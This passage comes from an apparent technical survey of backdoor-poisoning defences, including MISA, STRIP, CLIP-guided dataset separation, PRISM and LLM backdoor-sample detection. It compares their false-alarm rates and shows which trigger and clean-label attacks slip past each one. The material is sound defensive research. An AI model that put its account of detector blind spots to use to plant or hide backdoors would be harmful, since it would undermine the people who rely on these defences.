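MISA catches far more triggered inputs than STRIP, but on three of the four datasets its false-alarm rate is much higher than most owners would accept. Comparing it with STRIP at STRIP's 1% setting is therefore not quite fair. Kiourti and colleagues also compare the detectors over a range of thresholds, where MISA reaches an AUROC of 0.96 and STRIP's AUROC is lower.

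The remaining false alarms don't require a backdoor. On networks without one, MISA flagged 14.7% of inputs using the internal layers and 2.8% using only the pixels. One likely reason is that an ordinary object's defining features can act like a trigger. If the network recognises a boot by a few strong features, inserting them into a picture of a shirt may well change the prediction to "boot". Clean inputs with such features may also be the ones that keep low entropy under blending, in which case MISA would flag some of the same inputs that STRIP does. The published results don't show whether the two detectors' false alarms overlap.

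MISA also needs access to the network's internals and takes about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction, much longer than STRIP takes.

### Comparing the classifier with a second model

A stop sign may be easy for any competent classifier to recognize, so a network can be certain about one that has no trigger. A second model can identify such easy inputs. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang et al., 2025) applies this idea to training data, with CLIP as the second model. CLIP has learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and can classify an image by matching it to class names, without training on the task.

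For a training image $x$ with label $y$, the score under either model is

$$S(x)=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Xu and colleagues call this an entropy score, but it is the cross-entropy for the given label, not the Shannon entropy of the prediction. When a network is certain of the wrong class, the Shannon entropy is zero and the cross-entropy is very high. For a 60/40 prediction, the Shannon entropy is 0.97 bits regardless of the label, while the cross-entropy is 0.74 bits if the label is the more likely class and 1.32 bits if it is the less likely one.

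The defence first trains the suspicious network for five passes through the data. It then scores every image with this network and with CLIP, and converts the scores to percentile ranks. An image is a suspect if its CLIP score is in the highest 10% or its score under the suspicious network is in the lowest 10%. It counts as clean if it is in neither the highest 20% for CLIP nor the lowest 20% for the suspicious network. The remaining images belong to neither group. Finally, the defence fine-tunes the fully trained network to keep the labels of the clean images, forget those of the suspects, and move its predictions on the suspects towards CLIP's.

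Xu and colleagues define suspect images in two ways, and the difference matters for clean images with confident predictions. Their introduction describes suspects as images with a high score from CLIP and a low one from the suspicious network, so an image that is easy for both models would not be a suspect. Their formula uses "or" instead of "and", so any image among the easiest 10% for the suspicious network is a suspect, however easy it is for CLIP.

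Requiring both conditions would weaken the defence against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger to images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. CLIP's predictions match those labels, so its scores for poisoned and clean images overlap. The suspicious network's score is unreliable for clean-image attacks, which change labels without altering the images. The table gives the average success rate of each kind of attack on CIFAR-10 after the defence has used one score or both to select suspicious samples.

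| Scores used | Fixed trigger | Varying trigger | Clean-label | Clean-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP only | 0.6% | 4.7% | 46.4% | 3.6% |
| Suspicious network only | 1.0% | 57.7% | 1.3% | 38.7% |
| Either one | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A rule that requires both conditions selects only images that CLIP alone would also select, and CLIP alone left clean-label attacks with a 46% success rate. A confident clean image of the target class and a clean-label poisoned image can have the same pair of scores, since both models classify both images easily. When the scores match, a defender can't use them to clear the clean image without also clearing the poisoned one.

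The drawback is that the defence regularly flags clean images. Like *DLP*, it always treats part of the dataset as suspect, in this case between 10% and 20%. If 5% of the images are poisoned, at least half of the suspects are clean, and the rule selects at least 5.3% of all clean images. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this false-alarm rate, but the bound depends on an assumption about how well the scores separate clean images from poisoned ones. It also doesn't cover their own implementation, which trains and scores the network on the same images.

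On average, these false alarms do little harm to the fine-tuned networks. Over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. Splitting the data and fine-tuning took less than three minutes. With clean-label attacks, however, accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7% on traffic signs and from 51.6% to 48.7% on a subset of ImageNet. The abstract's figure of 0.3% for the largest loss of accuracy holds only for averages.

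The defence also needs CLIP's accuracy on the task to be well above chance. On photographed house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, and one attack with a varying trigger still succeeded every time after the defence. With a version of CLIP that was 38.8% accurate, that attack's success rate fell to 2.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, the defence still worked after Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy was 7.5%, which is 15 times the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

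### References for screening inputs in use

The clean-label problem arises because the poisoned training images really do belong to the target class. When the attacker later uses the backdoor, the picture normally shows something else, so a competent second model should disagree with the classifier. An incoming input has no label, but the defender can use the predicted class $c$ in its place and compute

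$$r(x)=\log_2\frac{p_{\text{classifier}}(c\mid x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(c\mid x)}$$

If the classifier and the reference both give "stop sign" 99% probability on a clean stop sign, $r$ is 0 bits, even though the prediction's entropy is close to zero. If the classifier gives "speed limit" 99% on a triggered stop sign and the reference gives that class 1%, $r$ is 6.6 bits. But $r$ can also be high for a clean input that the reference classifies poorly. If the classifier gives the correct class 99% and the reference gives it only 5%, $r$ is 4.3 bits.

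We can estimate how common such disagreements would be from the accuracies that Xu and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, CLIP is right 89.8% of the time and an ordinary classifier 95.4%, so they disagree on between 5.6% and 14.8% of clean images. On traffic signs, CLIP is right 32.6% of the time and the classifier 98.5%, so they disagree on at least 65.9% of clean images, and a detector that treated every disagreement as an attack would be useless.

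*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), by the same research group, proposes a detector of this kind called PRISM, which needs no clean training data. PRISM checks incoming images with a model that handles both images and text and is separate from the suspect classifier. To adapt this model to the task, PRISM supplements the class names with visual prototypes, which it learns from the images as they arrive. It adjusts its decisions through statistical monitoring instead of using a fixed threshold. The paper reports better results than earlier defences across 17 datasets and 11 attacks. Learning from incoming images makes sense for traffic signs, where class names alone are a poor guide, but some of the images that shape the prototypes may contain triggers.

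Other recent detectors clean training data with the help of a reference. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) has a small model answer each prompt in the dataset and sets aside examples whose recorded response is too far from that answer. The small model needs less than a tenth of the main model's parameters, but the method assumes that the same attacker hasn't compromised both models. *SCR* (2026) uses a small set of labelled clean images as its reference. It assumes that the defender controls training but doesn't know whether the data is poisoned, how much of it is, or which class is the target.

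Comparison with a reference can shift false alarms from easy clean inputs to unusual ones. In the bird experiment, the first of the two networks that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues trained disagreed with the labels of 98.5% of the poisoned images, but also with those of 94.6% of the clean pictures of water birds on land, compared with 5% for the common groups. A defender who used that network as the reference would flag the rare group almost as often as the poisoned images. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect a similar problem with small sets of clean reference images, because these rarely contain enough examples from rare groups. A set balanced across groups might avoid this, but they note that collecting enough labelled examples of the rare groups may be difficult.
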